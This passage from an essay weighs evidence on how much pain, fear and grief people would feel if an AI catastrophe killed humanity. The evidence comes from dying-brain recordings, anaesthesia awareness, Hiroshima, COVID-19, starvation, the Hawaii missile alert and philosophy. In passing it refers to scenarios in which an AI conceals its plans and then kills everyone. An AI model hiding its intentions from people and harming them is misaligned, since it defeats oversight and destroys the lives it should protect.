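Ten years later, some of the same researchers looked for the burst in people. In *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023) studied four comatose patients whose brain activity was recorded in intensive care as they died after doctors withdrew life support. In two of them, gamma activity rose sharply within seconds of the ventilator's removal, in one area to 391 times its earlier level. Part of the activity was in a region towards the back of the brain that some scientists consider essential to consciousness. The other two patients showed no such rise.

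Xu and colleagues say that their data suggest conscious processing but do not demonstrate it. None of the patients survived to report what, if anything, they experienced. Both patients with the burst had a history of seizures, and while the recordings showed no seizure in their last hours, electrodes on the scalp could have missed a small one deep in the brain. Muscle activity and movement also made the burst look somewhat larger than it was, but it remained after the researchers removed the muscle signals.

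Koch worries more about possible seizures than about the muscle signals, because nerve cells in a brain starved of oxygen are very prone to firing together. He would be more confident that the bursts reflect consciousness if researchers saw equally large ones in healthy people during unusual experiences, such as those caused by high doses of psychedelic drugs.

The patients' deaths also differed from the ones Yudkowsky imagines. The patients were already unconscious, and their hearts kept beating for 10 to 25 minutes after the ventilator was removed. The burst began while blood was still reaching the brain. In a healthy person whose circulation stopped all at once, the burst might be stronger or might not occur.

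A brain recording from an 87-year-old man adds to the uncertainty. According to *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain*, his gamma activity fell after his heart stopped but made up a larger share of his remaining brain activity. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, a 2024 critique, points out that the most striking increase came in the 30 seconds before cardiac arrest, unlike in the rats. He also had a brain injury and recent seizures.

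Even if these bursts reflect experience, it may not be unpleasant. Koch describes the researchers' suggestion that the two patients might have felt something like the peace that survivors report, and answers, "Perhaps." The recordings cannot show whether an experience was peaceful or terrible, so they give more reason for being unsure when consciousness ends than for believing that people suffer after they collapse.

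### What survivors remember

Another approach is to ask people whose hearts have stopped and started again. Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (AWARE-II), followed 567 cardiac arrests at 25 hospital sites. Of the 53 patients who survived, 28 completed interviews, and 11 of them reported memories or perceptions that suggested they had been conscious at some point.

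Their experiences varied. Six patients had what the researchers call a transcendent experience of death, and three had dreamlike experiences. Two remembered coming round while doctors were still pressing on their chests, and two remembered coming round afterwards. (These figures add up to 13, so some people must have fallen into more than one group.)

The researchers also tried to test awareness during resuscitation directly, by showing images on a screen and playing sounds through headphones. Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the sound, so it is hard to know when most of the remembered experiences took place. A person may feel sure that a dream happened while their heart was stopped when it actually happened an hour later.

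Some patients showed brain activity compatible with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. Only 85 of the 567 patients had their brain activity monitored, according to NYU Langone. They were receiving chest compressions, which push some blood to the brain. If everyone collapsed at once, nobody could give compressions, so this finding is a poor guide to how long the victims would stay conscious.

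The interviews may overstate or understate what dying people experience. They cover fewer than 5% of the original patients, and only those whose brains recovered well enough for them to talk. Live Science's *Surges of activity in the dying human brain* notes that people who survive differ from people who die, and that their experiences may differ too. The neurologist Daniel Kondziella told Live Science that one cannot tell from such an experience whether the person had a cardiac arrest, a faint or a narrow escape in traffic. Some of what survivors report may come from fear or fainting rather than from dying.

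Researchers have since begun to look for consciousness during operations in which surgeons cool the patient and deliberately stop the circulation, as in the 2025 feasibility study *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*. In these operations, researchers could know exactly when the blood stopped flowing, which they rarely know in an emergency. But the patients are cold and under anaesthesia, so even a clear result would not show what a healthy person feels when they collapse without warning.

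### A still body

The fact that someone did not move or cry out during a sudden death is weak evidence that they felt nothing, as studies of patients under general anaesthesia show.

Before some operations, doctors give a drug that paralyses the muscles. In the isolated-forearm technique, they first inflate a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still move that hand. Once the patient appears unconscious, someone tells them to squeeze. A patient who obeys appears to have heard and understood the instruction. Researchers call awareness of the outside world in this state connected consciousness.

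Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested 260 adults just after doctors had placed a breathing tube. Twelve (4.6%) responded with a squeeze, and five of those twelve squeezed again when asked to do so if they were in pain. None of the patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from it.

*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 338 people aged 18 to 40, because younger patients had responded more often. Of these, 37 (11%) responded, and about half of those signalled pain, according to Medical Brief. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) reports that nobody remembered the instructions, though one patient clearly recalled the surgery.

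Lennertz and colleagues also read the patients a nonsense sentence, to check that the hand movements were not random. Thirteen patients responded only to the instruction, and four responded only to the nonsense. This suggests that many of the responses were genuine, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and a few patients may have moved by chance.

In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, the anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit (2025) cautions against assuming that a squeeze is voluntary or proves consciousness. Patients in these studies rarely use the free hand to attract attention, even during surgery, and lie still until someone speaks to them. Pandit also suggests that partial paralysis may itself make the brain more alert.

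He also describes patients who wake fully while under the paralysing drug. This is very rare, at about one case in 8,000 in a large British study. The patients often found being unable to move more distressing than the pain, because paralysis was unfamiliar to them in a way that pain was not. Some felt as though they had been buried. A motionless person can therefore suffer badly without any visible injury to explain it.

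The forearm studies show that someone can signal pain, lie still and silent a few minutes later, and afterwards remember nothing, so forgetting pain does not mean it never happened. They do not show how often people stay aware after a sudden collapse, because the patients had a normal blood supply and were under drugs that affect the brain in complicated ways. A person whose heart has stopped soon loses the oxygen needed for consciousness.

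"Falls over dead" describes what an observer sees. A person could lose consciousness before reaching the floor, or lose muscle control first and lie there aware for several seconds, and the two might look the same. The word "dead" is also misleading, because a person's brain may keep working briefly after they collapse. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the observers would be collapsing too, so nobody could check whether the others were still aware.

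A victim who stayed conscious for three seconds after an injury to the foot would feel nothing from it for the first few tenths of a second. They could then feel a sharp pain and, a second or so later, a burning pain from slower signals. Another victim of the same attack might lose consciousness before any signal reached the brain. Without knowing how the attack would harm people, nobody can say which victim would be typical, or whether the harm would cause any pain.

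## What people go through when mass death takes hours or longer

People who take hours to die have far more time than the brain needs to feel pain. In most of the AI scenarios described earlier, some or all of the victims would live for hours, months or years after the first harm.

Nobody can observe those scenarios, but deaths from sudden attacks, epidemics and hunger, along with doctors' studies of how people die in ordinary times, give a rough idea of what people feel when dying is slow and what makes it better or worse. We can't use this evidence to predict how a superintelligence would kill.

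### Hiroshima

The atomic bomb exploded about 600 metres above Hiroshima at 8:15 a.m. on 6 August 1945. An all-clear had sounded at 7:31, and people were eating late breakfasts or going to work, according to the City of Hiroshima's *The Realities of the Atomic Bombing*. Almost nobody expected the attack. Many of those it killed lived for hours, days or weeks after the explosion. Atomic Archive's *How Many Were killed?* describes death "in an instant" and says that the victims "did not even know what it was that hit them", but this is true of only some of the dead.

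About 350,000 people were in Hiroshima when it was bombed, and the city government estimates that 140,000 of them had died by the end of December 1945. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* gives a range of 90,000 to 166,000 deaths within two to four months. The range is wide because the bombing destroyed military personnel records, whole families died with nobody left to report their deaths, and nobody knows how many forced labourers were there.

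It is even less clear how many people died in the first second, because the city's figures combine these deaths with all the others on the first day. About half of the people within 1.2 kilometres of the hypocentre, the point on the ground directly below the explosion, died that day, as did probably 80% to 100% of those closer in.

Even close to the centre, the heat arrived before the blast. The fireball's heat began to act 0.2 seconds after the explosion and stayed powerful at ground level for about three seconds. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014) reports that the blast took two seconds to travel one kilometre and that people without shelter within about 1.2 kilometres suffered fatal burns. A person standing in the open a kilometre away could therefore have had severe burns for a second or more before the blast hit, which is long enough to feel them.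 Nearer the hypocentre, the heat was stronger and the blast came sooner, so some people there may have felt nothing.

Many people who survived the Hiroshima blast died in the fires that followed. The heat set houses alight in the city centre, and kitchen fires spread through collapsed homes elsewhere. The fires were worst roughly two to seven hours after the explosion. The City of Hiroshima says that countless people burned alive under fallen buildings. The blast had knocked some people unconscious, but anyone awake under a collapsed house might have spent hours in pain, aware that the fire was getting closer.

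Radiation killed more slowly. People who received a high dose usually began vomiting within a few hours. Over the following days and weeks they had diarrhoea, bled and lost their hair. Those with the worst damage to the gut could die within 10 to 20 days. Others died a month or two after the bombing because their bone marrow had stopped making enough blood cells, which made them prone to bleeding and infection. The city also lists fever, headaches, insomnia and exhaustion as symptoms, and reports that many people who had seemed uninjured fell ill and died days or months later.

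ICAN, a campaign against nuclear weapons, tells the story of Toru and Aiko Ikemoto, a brother and sister aged seven and nine who were indoors about a kilometre from the hypocentre. Within four or five days they had hair loss, fevers and bleeding gums. Both recovered from this first illness, but Toru died at 11 and Aiko at 29 from later effects of the radiation.

These slow radiation deaths were a minority. *The Effects of the Explosion*, a British text on atomic attack, attributes at most 15% of the deaths in Japan to radiation, over 50% to flame burns and blast, and more than 20% to the flash of heat. For Hiroshima, 15% of the city's total would be 21,000 people. The split is approximate because people near the centre often had burns, wounds and radiation damage at once. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Acute Death Due to Radiation* says it is impossible to sort the deaths of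 the first few weeks by cause.

The Hiroshima attack was over in seconds, but the deaths it caused took anywhere from a moment to several months. A few hundred metres or a wall could change what happened to a person. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* reports that when the second bomb fell on Nagasaki three days later, people inside tunnel shelters escaped injury unless they were in the entrance shaft. Hills confined the worst damage there to one valley.

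Even if a superintelligence were far more precise than a bomb from 1945, as someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations could argue, it might control who dies without controlling when they die. To kill everyone quickly, an attack would have to reach people in tunnels, cellars and aircraft as fast and as strongly as people in the street.

### Epidemic disease

COVID-19 killed more slowly than the biological attack in *AI 2027*, so it is a better guide to the slower kind of pandemic that leaders of AI companies say they fear.

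Some of the best early evidence comes from palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of seriously ill people. *Characteristics, symptom management and outcomes of 101 patients with COVID-19* (Lovell, Maddocks and colleagues, 2020) draws on the notes of patients whom doctors at two London hospital trusts referred to palliative care teams in March 2020. Half of the patients were 82 or older, and 75 of the 101 had died by 30 March.

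Breathlessness was the most common symptom, affecting 67 patients. Forty-three were agitated, 36 were drowsy and 24 had symptoms of delirium, which is sudden, severe confusion. Only 23 had pain, so asking only about pain would have missed most of what these patients were going through. Struggling to breathe can be terrifying even if nothing hurts. Lovell and colleagues suggest that patients may also have been distressed because they were getting worse so quickly and because visiting restrictions kept their families away.

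Most of the COVID-19 patients referred to palliative care probably took days to die. Half had been in hospital for at least four days before the referral, and Cicely Saunders International's *Early data on symptoms and outcomes for COVID-19 patients* (2020) reports that most died less than three days after palliative care began. These figures do not include the illness before admission or show when each person lost consciousness.

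The study also lacks data on severity because the researchers only took symptoms from doctors' and nurses' notes, so a patient who was slightly short of breath counts the same as one who was gasping. It covered only patients whose doctors had asked for palliative care, and few of those came from intensive care, where about half of COVID-19 patients were dying. The pattern of symptoms does recur in a larger group. *Specialized palliative care for hospitalized patients with SARS-CoV-2 infection* analyses a European registry of 7,292 patients from 2020 and 2021, and the main symptoms of those who received specialist palliative care were breathlessness, delirium and extreme tiredness.

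A disease that killed everyone could feel very different from COVID-19, which mostly killed old people who were already ill. Such a disease would also kill healthy children and young adults, who might stay alert for longer or decline faster.

### Starvation

In the story by Critch and Tsimerman in which nobody intends to kill, most of the last people starve. A faster attack could also starve its survivors by stopping farming, transport or the supply of clean water and fuel.

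Much of what researchers know about how people experience long hunger comes from the Minnesota Starvation Experiment, which began in 1944. The Allies expected to find huge numbers of starving people as they liberated Europe and wanted to learn how to feed them back to health. According to *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding*, 36 men volunteered. *Modeling transitions in body composition* describes 32 of them as conscientious objectors aged 20 to 33 in good physical condition. The men ate normally for 12 weeks, lived on about half their usual food for 24 weeks, and then spent 20 weeks recovering. No volunteer lost more than a quarter of his original weight.

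*Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute* reports that nearly all the men were unsteady on their feet, weak, sore and quick to tire by the time they reached their lowest weight. They neglected their appearance, became indecisive, and no longer wanted to make plans or spend time with other people. Their scores for depression and for anxiety about their health rose sharply on a standard personality questionnaire, then returned to normal once the men had eaten enough to regain weight.

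The men also became restless and irritable. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* reports that some had violent or angry impulses and some went on sudden spending sprees. It adds that social norms often break down in real famines. Hunger may therefore make people harder to live with when they most need one another's help.

All this happened to healthy young men who were in no danger of starving to death. In a real famine, the same misery could begin months before a person died and would probably be worse. The volunteers knew when the hunger would end and that the researchers would then feed them. A parent starving at the end of the world would have no such assurance and might also be watching a child go hungry.

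People close to death from hunger might be in great distress, or they might be too drowsy to notice much. The Minnesota results don't show which, because the volunteers had eaten far more than the prisoners whom the Allies found in Nazi camps, some of whom had gone without enough food for years.

### Ordinary dying

Everyone dies eventually, and many ordinary deaths are hard, so it would be misleading to compare a slow catastrophe with a world in which people die peacefully in their sleep.

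The best-known evidence on this comes from SUPPORT, a large American project. *Perceptions by Family Members of the Dying Experience* (Lynn, Teno and colleagues, 1997) draws on interviews with people, mostly close relatives, who had made decisions for 3,357 patients who later died. The patients came from five teaching hospitals, and each either had one of nine serious illnesses or was at least 80 years old.

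According to the interviews, 55% of the patients were conscious during their last three days. Of those, four in ten were in severe pain most of the time, or about 22% of all the patients (0.55 × 0.4). Almost eight in ten had severe fatigue, more than a quarter were in moderately low spirits, and 63% found their physical or emotional symptoms hard to tolerate.

These are relatives' impressions, which can be wrong in either direction. A daughter might mistake a reflex for a grimace of pain, or think her father was comfortable when he was too weak to complain. Care may also have improved since the 1990s. In a Swedish study of deaths in intensive care, *Satisfaction with end-of-life care and self-rated health among bereaved family members*, only 7.3% of relatives thought the patient had a very difficult time in the last hours. But that study asked a different question about a shorter period,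 so comparing the two results does not show that severe pain has become five times rarer.

Serious health-related suffering is suffering from illness that a person cannot relieve without professional help, a broader category than pain at the end of life. According to Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%*, 73.5 million people worldwide needed palliative care for such suffering in 2021, and around 80% of them lived in low- and middle-income countries. The number had risen 74% since 1990, and population growth explains only about half of the increase.

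The 73.5 million include people living with a serious illness as well as people dying of one, so this is not a count of painful deaths. It does show that suffering is already common on an enormous scale. In a slow catastrophe, billions of people, including many who would otherwise have been well for decades, would suffer within the same few weeks or years, most of them without a doctor.

### Coma and delirium

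Someone who takes days to die may be in a coma for much of that time and feel nothing. Interviews with patients' families suggest that this is common, since 45% of the patients were unconscious in their last three days.

The same 45% can't be subtracted from every slow death, because those patients were old or had been seriously ill. A healthy person with burns or a trapped leg might stay awake much longer. Treatment also makes some patients drowsy. Of the 58 continuous infusions in the London study, 50 contained a sedative. For people dying without medical care, only the illness or injury itself would cause unconsciousness.

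Delirium is harder to judge than coma because a delirious person is still conscious. Confusion may keep someone from knowing that they are dying, but it can also make them see threats that are not there or fail to recognise the person holding their hand. Some delirious patients are agitated and others are quiet, but the quiet ones may still be distressed. As with the patients under anaesthesia, forgetting the experience later does not prove that they felt nothing.

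It seems reasonable to count delirium, but not coma, as time spent suffering, though nobody knows how bad the delirious hours are. For a disease like COVID-19, where about a quarter of the London patients had delirium, counting it could noticeably change an estimate of how long people suffered.

### Dying without care

Palliative care can relieve a good deal of this suffering. Of the 58 London patients given an infusion, 13 died before anyone could assess its effect. It helped at least partly in 40 of the other 45. Lovell and colleagues warn that these judgements were subjective, but they found that fairly small doses often eased breathlessness and agitation.

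That treatment needs medicine, a pump and someone to set it up. In the four weeks of the study, the number of COVID-19 patients referred for palliative care rose from 2 a week to 51, in hospitals that still had power and most of their staff. Of the 1,013 patients in the European registry who died in hospital, 789 (78%) had received no specialist palliative care. They did not necessarily all die in distress, because ordinary ward staff may have relieved many of their symptoms. But hospitals recorded personal contact with friends or relatives around the time of death for only 30% of patients without specialist care, compared with 52% of those with it.

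Many people already live without pain relief. *Towards opioid access without excess* describes unrelieved pain as a pandemic that mainly affects more than 50 million people in low- and middle-income countries, largely because they cannot get opioids. A catastrophe that killed or disabled doctors, nurses, pharmacists and drivers would spread this problem to rich countries. It would also affect people the attack had not injured. For example, a woman with advanced cancer might survive the first week unharmed and then run out of morphine.

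Losing medical care would shorten some deaths. In the American study, a quarter of the patients had been on a ventilator and four in ten had a feeding tube, and without such treatment some of them would have died sooner and had less time to suffer. But other people would die who could have recovered with care. According to the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the dose of radiation that half of those exposed can survive is at least twice as high with adequate medical care as without it. Without hospitals, many people who could have survived radiation sickness would go through the whole illness and then die.

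After the bombing of Hiroshima, people came into the city from elsewhere to look for relatives and care for the injured, and many of them later fell ill. If the same thing happened everywhere at once, there would be no unharmed towns nearby for helpers to come from.

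## Fear beforehand and grief between the first deaths and the last

Someone whose death is too quick to hurt may still suffer for days before it. Suppose an attack reaches a woman a week after it begins and destroys her brain in a hundredth of a second. She feels no pain from the injury, but she may have spent the week listening to the news, trying to reach her parents and telling her children that everything would be all right.

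A victim's fear depends on when she learns that death is coming (*W*), and her grief depends on when other people die and when she hears about it. Neither depends much on how fast the injury kills her.

### From the first warning to the last death

A worldwide killing that took days or longer could pass through several stages, each with its own kinds of distress.

| Stage | What people know | Fear | Grief | Plans and projects |
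|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings, perhaps for years | Some experts expect a catastrophe, but nobody knows when or how | Occasional for many, severe for some | Little | A few people change long-term plans, such as whether to have children |
| Specific warning, minutes to months ahead | An attack is coming | Widespread | For people they expect to lose | Long-term projects lose their point |
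| First deaths | Some places have the news and others do not | Spreads with the news | Among the first families affected | Continue where the news has not arrived |
| Most deaths | Nearly everyone still conscious knows | Almost universal | Widespread | Staying alive and finding relatives replace most other aims |
| Last deaths | The survivors may suspect that they are the last | Varies, as some may be too exhausted or numb | Many have lost everyone | Nobody is left to inherit anything |

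An event can skip some of these stages. In the attack Yudkowsky describes, the AI conceals its plans, so there is no specific warning, and the last deaths follow the first within seconds. The only fear people could feel would be general worry beforehand and perhaps a second or two of alarm. The attack in *AI 2027* also comes without a specific warning, but it lasts long enough for news of the first deaths to frighten people who are still alive. The slow starvation that Critch and Tsimerman describe could include every stage.

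### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent out a missile warning by mistake during a drill. It went out at 8:07 a.m. and was withdrawn at 8:45, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. The alert was broadcast over radio, television and smartphones, with instructions to seek shelter from a ballistic missile and the statement that this was "NOT A DRILL" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

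Matthew LoPresti, a state legislator, told CNN that he prayed with his children in the bathtub. Others hurried to shelters and crowded the highways, according to *Ballistic Missile Threat Inbound. This Is Not a Drill*. But Science Focus' *Missile threat?* cites a University of Georgia study which found that most people first went to social media or major news outlets to check whether the warning was true. They therefore spent part of the 38 minutes in doubt, and probably not all of them felt certain that they were about to die.

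Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver of the University of California, Irvine, studied the fear using more than 1.2 million Twitter posts from over 14,000 people who followed Hawaiian organisations. The posts covered the six weeks before the alert and the three weeks after it. Jones and Silver estimated anxiety from the kinds of words people used.

While people waited for the missile, the anxiety in their posts rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes, according to UCI's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. If the increases compound, anxiety rose by about 9% over the 38-minute alert (1.034^(38/15) ≈ 1.09).

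Fear may have risen by more than the 9% rise in anxious language suggests, because someone hiding in a bathroom with two children may not post anything, and someone who follows a Honolulu radio station may live in California. The direction of the change is more informative than its size. It matches earlier laboratory experiments, in which people waiting for an unavoidable threat such as an electric shock became more anxious as it drew closer, according to the magazine The Psychologist. If fear rises the same way before a real attack, it would be worst in the last minutes of the warning.

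Some people's posts stayed more anxious for at least two days, even though the agency and a local member of Congress had posted corrections that 35,000 users shared. This was most noticeable among people who had seemed the least anxious before. That may be partly a statistical effect, because people whose posts are unusually calm one month tend to look more ordinary the next. Similar anxiety could follow a failed attack or occur between the waves of a slow one, but a complete extinction would leave nobody alive to feel it.

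No missile was on its way to Hawaii, so belief alone caused the fear. Warnings like Jacob Coxon's can also make people afraid of extinction by AI now, whether or not it ever happens. This worry is usually much milder than the fear of an incoming missile, but it can last much longer. Someone who worries for ten minutes a day worries for about 61 hours a year.

That distress matters, but only the extra fear that an actual attack would cause, through a specific warning or the first deaths, should be counted as part of the attack's harm. A man who worries about AI for forty years and then dies of old age has gone through the same worry without an attack.

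### Survivors who remembered calm

Some people who have come close to death remember little fear. In 1892 the Swiss geologist Albert Heim described his own climbing accident and compared it with the accounts of more than 20 other survivors, most of them climbers. He concluded that 95% of people who had faced death had felt a sense of well-being. Martinovic (2015), in *Experiencing death to improve life*, reports that the psychiatrist Russell Noyes and the psychologist Roy Kletti translated Heim's article in 1972. Noyes later contacted other accident survivors and filled 250 folders with their letters.

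Noyes thought that extreme danger could split a person's mind into a part that acts and a part that watches from a distance, which he called depersonalisation. The detachment might protect the person from terror, while unusually fast thinking helped them save themselves. If most people reacted like this, a short warning before an attack would cause much less suffering than one might expect.

Noyes's own findings are less reassuring than Heim's. In *The Experience of Dying* (1972), Noyes describes an initial phase in which people recognise the danger, feel afraid and struggle, and only then accept that they will die. He adds that not everyone goes through the phases in the same order or reaches all of them. A person with three seconds to live might get no further than the fear. *Depersonalization in Accident Victims and Psychiatric Patients* (1977) found that just under a third of the accident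 victims had experienced the detached state. Anxiety almost certainly helped to bring it on, which suggests that many of those who felt detached had been frightened first.

Other survivors remember terror. The injured patients in *Memories of being injured and patients' care trajectory after physical trauma* recalled panic, fear of dying, and worry about what would happen to their children. One of them, whose car had skidded off a motorway, described seeing a whole life in a second. Noyes associated this kind of rapid review with the approach of acceptance, but these patients' accounts suggest it can come during panic.

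All these accounts come from survivors, and calm people may be more likely to survive. Suppose 100 people are caught in a fire, and half stay calm while the other half freeze in terror. If 40 of the calm people escape but only 10 of the terrified ones do, 80% of the survivors will remember being calm, although only half of the people in the fire were. Something similar may happen in real disasters. The Flight Safety Foundation says survivors often report seeing others who seemed too afraid to move, even when moving would have helped them. It cites an estimate that 10 to 15% of people react to mortal danger this way. The estimate is rough, because an onlooker cannot tell what a motionless person feels.

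This bias is probably weaker for Heim's climbers, because their survival must have depended more on luck than on their state of mind. But they also chose to tell their stories to a fellow climber, and someone with a strange and peaceful memory may be keener to do that than someone who remembers only terror.

Memory can also change how long an experience seems to have lasted. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) had volunteers drop 31 metres into a safety net while looking at a device that measured how quickly they could see. Afterwards, the volunteers judged that their own falls had lasted 36% longer than other people's, but the device showed no sign that their vision had sped up. The slow motion people often report may therefore come partly from memory. Victims of a very fast attack would have no time to remember it, so it would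 be wrong to assume that three seconds of fear would feel like a minute.

People may also go numb. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton says in Time's *Air Crash Survivors* that people in a sudden catastrophe begin almost at once to shut down emotionally and "simply cease to feel". One crash survivor had no memory of his wife unfastening his seat belt and the two of them walking away. He may have felt little at the time, or the memory may just not have lasted.

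People can have peaceful near-death experiences without being close to death. In *Prevalence of near-death experiences in people with and without REM sleep intrusion*, 289 of 1,034 people said they had had a near-death experience, but 45% of those 289 thought that the situation had not truly threatened their lives. Only 106 of the 289 experiences met the usual research criteria. These experiences are therefore a poor guide to how a typical person feels while dying.

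### Knowing that it is the end

A climber who thinks he is about to die can still believe that his family is safe at home, but someone who understood that an extinction was happening would not have that comfort.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of human extinction, has developed this point into what Torres calls the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis, which holds that dying out may cause the people then alive a kind of suffering that other disasters usually do not. In hard times, people comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world. If they know that it is, they lose that comfort, and Torres expects hopelessness, despair and panic to follow. The idea is about two centuries old. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic destroys almost all of humanity, and the narrator, eventually the only person left, is desperately lonely.

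In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) explains in more detail why people might react so badly. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Although they would never see the disaster, he thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent to it.

One reason is that anyone they love who is still alive on that day will die suddenly and, in most cases, too early. Scheffler thinks this alone would horrify people, even if the rest of humanity survived.

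But Scheffler also expects people to lose interest in much of what they do. His main example is research into a cure for cancer, which may not succeed until far in the future and is valuable because it would help many people over a long time. Either feature could make a project seem pointless if the world were about to end. The same goes for much of politics, engineering and environmental protection. He thinks that people would be less willing to have children, and he is unsure whether artists and historians would carry on. The pursuit of comfort and pleasure would probably be least affected, though Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the lectures in book form, suggests that people might lose their taste even for simple pleasures.

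Scientists know they will die, yet many work happily on problems that nobody will solve in their lifetimes. Scheffler argues that they would be discouraged if they believed that nobody would benefit from their work after their deaths either. He concludes that humanity's survival matters more to people, in some respects, than their own survival, because so much of what they care about depends on it. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, he acknowledges the "deep terror" that many feel about their own deaths, but thinks that humanity's disappearance would be a greater threat to their ability to care about other things.

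Scheffler admits that these are guesses about how people would react, and that nobody can check them. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, grants that Scheffler may be right but doubts that people ought to react that way. Timmerman's example is Alice, a sculptor who is carving ice for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by morning, and nobody will photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that everyone has become infertile and that humanity will die out with the present generation. The same visitors will enjoy her work as much as before, so it seems a mistake for her to think it less worthwhile. Timmerman adds that most people spend their time on projects that, like Alice's, benefit people who already exist, and that those who lose a long-term project could take up one of these instead.

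This may be good advice, but someone in despair may be unable to follow it. A reaction also hurts just as much when it is unreasonable.

Timmerman points out that Scheffler leaves open whether other people know about the asteroid. If they did, many might stop working, the economy might collapse, and people might resort to violence to get food. Timmerman sets this possibility aside because it is obviously bad and raises no philosophical puzzle. In a real warning, though, such a breakdown could cause more suffering than the loss of meaning.

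Most of Scheffler's argument applies only to a long warning. A cancer researcher with ten minutes to live will stop working because she has no time, so she does not need to decide whether the research is still worthwhile. She will probably be thinking about her family. Scheffler notes that horror at the deaths of loved ones may be so strong that other reactions are hard to notice. In the first minutes of an attack, that horror would probably overwhelm them.

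The despair Torres describes also depends on people believing that everyone will die. During the Hawaii alert, people had reason to think the rest of the world would survive. Someone who saw strangers collapsing in the street would not know what was happening on other continents and might keep hoping for help. That person could take hours or days to conclude that humanity was ending. Survivors in a bunker, or people watching food run out over several years, would have plenty of time to reach that conclusion. People who reached it wrongly, during a disaster that humanity survived, could feel the same despair.

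### How many relatives a victim would outlive

If everyone died at the same moment, nobody would outlive a relative. If the deaths took a week, nearly everyone would.

Suppose that each person has nine close relatives, counting partners, parents, grandparents, siblings and children, and that everyone dies at a random moment during the week. A woman and her nine relatives make ten people, and she is equally likely to come anywhere in the order of their deaths. The number of relatives who die before her is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9:

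(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) ÷ 10 = 4.5

On average, she outlives four or five of the people closest to her. She has a one in ten chance of dying before all of them and the same chance of dying last.

The average would be the same if the order were not random, because whenever two relatives die at different times, one outlives the other. Eight billion people with nine relatives each form 36 billion pairs (8 billion × 9 ÷ 2), and each pair produces one bereavement, which again comes to 4.5 per person. If the old died before the young, the young would bear most of these losses.

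How long people grieve depends on how long the killing takes. If two people die at random moments in a week, the average gap between their deaths is a third of a week, or about 56 hours. The woman would die after 3.5 days on average. The first of the ten deaths in her family, which may be her own, would come after an average of 7 ÷ 11, or about 0.6 days. The average victim would therefore live for nearly three days after first losing a close relative, though they might be unconscious for part of that time.

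If all the deaths took six hours instead, the average gap between two of them would be two hours. If they took three seconds, it would be one second. The average victim would then still outlive 4.5 relatives, but hardly anyone would have time to find out. Even if the deaths were not simultaneous, there would therefore be almost no bereavement as long as people died before news of their relatives' deaths could reach them.

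If an actual attack moved from place to place, people in the same house would often die close together, which would shorten their grief but make them more likely to watch one another die. Relatives in different cities might die days apart. If the telephones failed, a father might never learn that his daughter had died, and could spend his last days wondering whether she was alive. The figure of nine leaves out close friends and counts an estranged brother the same as a child.

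Scheffler thinks that most people would not want to outlive everyone they love, partly because of the grief and loneliness they would feel. For people who die before their loved ones, the pain of separation is "folded into" the single disaster of their own deaths. Simultaneous deaths would give everyone this advantage. But people can grieve in advance, so a mother who knows that she and her son will die at the same moment tomorrow may still mourn him tonight. Psychiatrists in the 1960s wrote about "anticipatory grief", and Noyes compared the distress of dying patients to that of people who had already lost someone, as Martinovic describes.

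### Whether it is better not to know

A long religious tradition treats sudden death as worse than death with warning, even though an attack without warning might seem the kindest if fear and grief need time and knowledge. In the Latin Litany of the Saints, worshippers ask God to protect them from a sudden and unforeseen death, and the Church of England's *Book of Common Prayer* contains a similar plea. Many believers think a person who dies without time to repent may suffer for it afterwards.

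People without religious beliefs can also want time to prepare. Many seriously ill patients want to put their affairs in order, make decisions for themselves and say goodbye, although plenty of healthy people say they would like to die in their sleep. In the 1960s Noyes and others argued that incurably ill people might benefit from facing death in advance, despite the distress it caused. The best-known account of this process, by the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, describes a movement from denial to acceptance and remains controversial. These patients had much longer to prepare than the people of Hawaii did.

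They also expected the world to go on without them, and much of the value of preparing for death depends on that. Scheffler observes that people value wills largely because wills let them help what they care about after they die. In an extinction, nobody would be left to inherit a house or take in the children. People could still apologise, pray, go home or sit with someone they loved. The alert gave LoPresti reason to be terrified, but he also used part of it to pray with his children.

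A man who dies without warning does not suffer over a missed chance to call his sister, because suffering has to be conscious and he never knew he was missing the chance. He may still have lost something. Suppose his sister had sent him a letter forgiving him for an old quarrel, and somebody had burned it before he could read it. Many people would say that he had lost something important, even though he never knew about the letter. Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for a person would disagree about the letter itself, but could still agree that reading it would have been a good experience and that he missed it.

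If the lost goodbye counts, a warning would be worth having only when the good it allowed outweighed the fear it caused. Five seconds of warning would probably bring only fear. An hour might be enough for people at home with their families to say goodbye, but not for a nurse across the city or a sailor at sea. A year would give nearly everyone time, but it would also bring a year of dread and perhaps the social collapse that Timmerman describes.

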